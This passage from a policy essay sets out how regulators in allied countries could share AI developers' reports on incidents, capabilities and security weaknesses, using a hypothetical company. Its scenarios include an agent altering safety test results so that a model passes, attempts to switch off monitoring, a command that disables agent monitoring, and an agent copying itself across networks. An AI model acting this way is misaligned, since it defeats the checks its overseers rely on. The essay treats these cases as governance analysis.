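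Companies have already disclosed such figures. *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026) reports that AISI told the prime minister in November that OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at about twice its researchers' pay, excluding shares.

Industry totals would hide less than they seem to, because the industry has so few companies. Suppose three developers have an average computing share of 70%. If two of them have published their shares, 78% and 64%, anyone can work out that the third company's share is 68%.

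#### Incidents

Marram recorded 14 attempts by its models to subvert research. In the most serious one, an agent altered the results of a safety test so that a new model would pass. The core college should hear about it within a day because other companies may be relying on similar agents. The other 13 can wait for the quarterly report.

Those 13 smaller incidents still matter because several minor attempts to switch off monitoring might together amount to a serious problem. Gomez and colleagues recommend assessing incidents with the same cause together. But the total is hard to interpret, because it would rise if Marram's models behaved worse or if Marram got better at catching them. The report should describe how the company detected each attempt. Members of the wider college don't need names or technical details, but they do need to know what kind of behaviour to look for.

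#### Capability results

An unreleased Marram model can now complete most research projects that the company would give a junior employee. Thurnherr would put this result in the top tier until the model's release, because a leak could help competitors and rival states. However, if nobody abroad sees the result before then, AISI cannot repeat the test and other governments have less time to prepare. Giving the core college early access is a reasonable compromise.

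The form of a report matters as much as its timing, because testers often have to find special methods to bring out a model's dangerous abilities, and a criminal could use those methods if the report described them. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) calls for standards that would let companies report test results while protecting privacy, and says researchers still need to work out how to summarise them.

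#### Unrepaired security weaknesses

Marram has found a command that switches off the software monitoring its agents, and has not yet fixed the flaw. If only Marram uses this software, foreign authorities can do nothing about the flaw, so telling them adds risk without benefit. If companies in Britain use it too, Britain's cyber-defence agency needs the details immediately.

A home supervisor might keep a weakness secret for too long, either to spare the company embarrassment or because its country's intelligence agencies find the weakness useful. After a set period, such as 90 days, it could be required to tell the core college that an unrepaired weakness exists and explain the delay, still without describing the weakness.

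#### Training methods

Marram has also discovered a way to train models with half the computing power. The college needs to know about the saving, because it means stronger models may arrive sooner, but it does not normally need to know how the method works. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) similarly proposes yearly confidential disclosures between the United States and China that would leave out algorithms and model weights.

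The valsartan case shows why there should be an exception, because regulators needed the manufacturing details. If Marram's method taught models to hide their reasoning, authorities would need to find out whether other developers were using it. An expert from the core college could then read the description in the United States without taking a copy, as foreign scientists do at the FDA.

### What could stop it working

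#### Nearly all the developers are American

Many countries with large banks also host foreign ones, so a supervisor that withholds information about its own banks can expect the same treatment abroad. AI lacks this balance. CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) pointed out that almost all the developers covered by the EU's rules for the most powerful models were American, so US allies would nearly always be the ones requesting information.

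The US government also has a reason to refuse. Hits Radio's *Burnham says AI safety should be an issue for governments* reports that the White House is wary of any measure that could weaken American companies' position against Asian rivals. In September, President Trump told the United Nations that he would resist attempts to rein in "super intelligence". Hours later, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, asked the same audience for a single set of global standards.

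Allies do have resources and information to offer in return. AISI has a far bigger budget than its American counterpart and a record of testing the most advanced models. The EU's AI Office gets its own incident reports, which must include the chain of events, an analysis of the cause and any patterns the company has noticed, according to *Global AI Governance Overview* (2025). Hosts also see harm that developers cannot. Marram's records may show that someone asked its model about a hospital's computers, but the hospital and its government will know whether an attack followed.

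Incident data is probably the more durable advantage, because Washington could pay for better testers at home but would still depend on other governments for much of its information about incidents abroad.

An agreement among a small group of allies may also be politically easier than global rules. Stan (2026), in *'Rise to this moment'*, reports that Burnham's UN speech brought a British-American partnership on AI defence. PYMNTS describes a proposal for an American-led coalition that would supervise access to the most powerful models and exclude China. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, reportedly agreed that the United States could lead in setting standards. Burnham's proposed Manchester Compact, which he wants to pursue through the G20, would be broader and include incident reporting, according to EconoTimes' *UK PM Burnham Puts Human Control of AI at Center* (2026). An American-led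 coalition is more likely to get American reports, but its members would have less say over what those reports contain.

#### Hosts have no licence to withdraw

A bank's host supervisor can refuse permission for a branch if the home supervisor tells it too little. Marram doesn't need a branch because people use its models over the internet, and no ally can stop it from training a new one in Texas. Many hosts have not even adopted the powers available to them. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* found that eight jurisdictions have no duty to report serious incidents caused by general-purpose AI, including Canada, which has a body for evaluating models.

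The best reply is that hosts control access to their markets. The EU already attaches conditions to the sale of powerful models. Without waiting for a new law, other governments could require reports from any developer that wants a public contract or a grid connection for a data centre. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) compares its proposal for supervision by contract with the New York clearing house. Before the United States had a central bank, the clearing house examined its member banks by agreement and could expel those that failed.

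But cutting off a developer would also hurt the host. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) argues that allied defenders need access to the same capabilities that make governments want to restrict frontier AI. A country that banned Marram's best model might lose its best tool for finding flaws in its own software. The threat of a ban also puts little pressure on Marram over a model it uses only internally. Threatening market access is therefore a good way to get reports about products on sale, but a much weaker way to get the quarterly report on AI research.

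*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) suggests another incentive, which is to let countries import advanced chips only if they comply with international safeguards. This would give allies a strong reason to protect the information they received. It would give the United States less reason to share, since it builds on export controls that the country already runs.

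#### Recipients could use the reports themselves

A bank supervisor that reads Tarn's plans has no bank of its own to benefit from them, but a government that reads Marram's report may have spies who would like to exploit the unrepaired weakness and a domestic AI company that could use the training method. Even reporting the weakness to a defensive agency may not help much, because the agency may be part of an intelligence service, as Britain's National Cyber Security Centre is part of GCHQ.

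The home government faces the same temptation. Mehta warns that it could use safety reports to track companies' capabilities, force companies to cooperate with intelligence services, or punish those that have fallen out of favour. The safeguards Mehta proposes include legal limits on the use of reports, penalties for breaking those limits, and an oversight board with members from the companies and civil society.

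These rules would deter a regulator from helping a local company, because the company might reveal the leak by suddenly adopting Marram's method. They would deter spies less, because their use of a weakness may never be discovered. It is safer not to share the most tempting material. Trend figures and descriptions of past incidents are useful for safety but have limited value to an intelligence agency, so authorities could share them even without fully trusting each other.

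#### A leaked method cannot be recalled

Most banking secrets lose their value with time, and a central bank can lend to a sound bank if a leak causes a run. Mehta points out that AI has no equivalent of this rescue. If Marram's training method leaked, any competitor with enough chips could use it, and nobody could undo the leak. Thurnherr adds that leaked test results could show rivals which lines of research are promising.

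However, the harm from a leak varies greatly between parts of the report. If a recipient has a 2% chance of leaking its files each year, as assumed earlier, and Marram repairs a weakness within 30 days, the chance that the recipient leaks it before then is about 0.17%. For a method that stays valuable for three years, the chance of a leak in that time is 5.9%, about 35 times as high. This is a good reason to share weaknesses with those who can repair them and to keep methods at home.

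Sharing methods only with the home supervisor also has drawbacks. Hosts would have to trust that supervisor to recognise when a method was dangerous and tell them. Methods also spread when researchers change jobs, so they may not stay secret as long as the company hopes. Still, the rest of the report is very useful to other governments, and a developer that feared its methods would leak might stop writing them down for anyone.

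#### Harm may come before the college meets

If one of Marram's agents sabotaged a test on 2 January, the college would read about it in mid-May, more than four months later. That delay might be tolerable for a bank's credit policy, but Mehta estimates that AI capabilities change over weeks or quarters. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that many of their measures record automation that has already happened. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* argues that periodic inspections and standard reports cannot by themselves keep up with a fast-moving industry. Borgogno and Perrazzelli want authorities to have arrangements they can trigger instantly.

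A college would be poorly suited to urgent warnings, which is why serious incidents need the separate 24-hour duty. But it can make those warnings more useful, because an official who gets a call at night will act faster if they know the caller and have rehearsed what to do, as the authorities had before the rescue of Credit Suisse. Quarterly figures also suit some harms better than urgent warnings do. Gomez and colleagues give the example of psychological harm from long use of chatbots, which has no single starting event and may show up only as a change in the numbers.

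Some harm would happen too fast for regulators to prevent by sharing reports. If an agent can break into a network and copy itself elsewhere within minutes, only the developer's own controls can stop it in time. A warning within 24 hours could still help other countries find the copies and fix the same vulnerability in their own systems.
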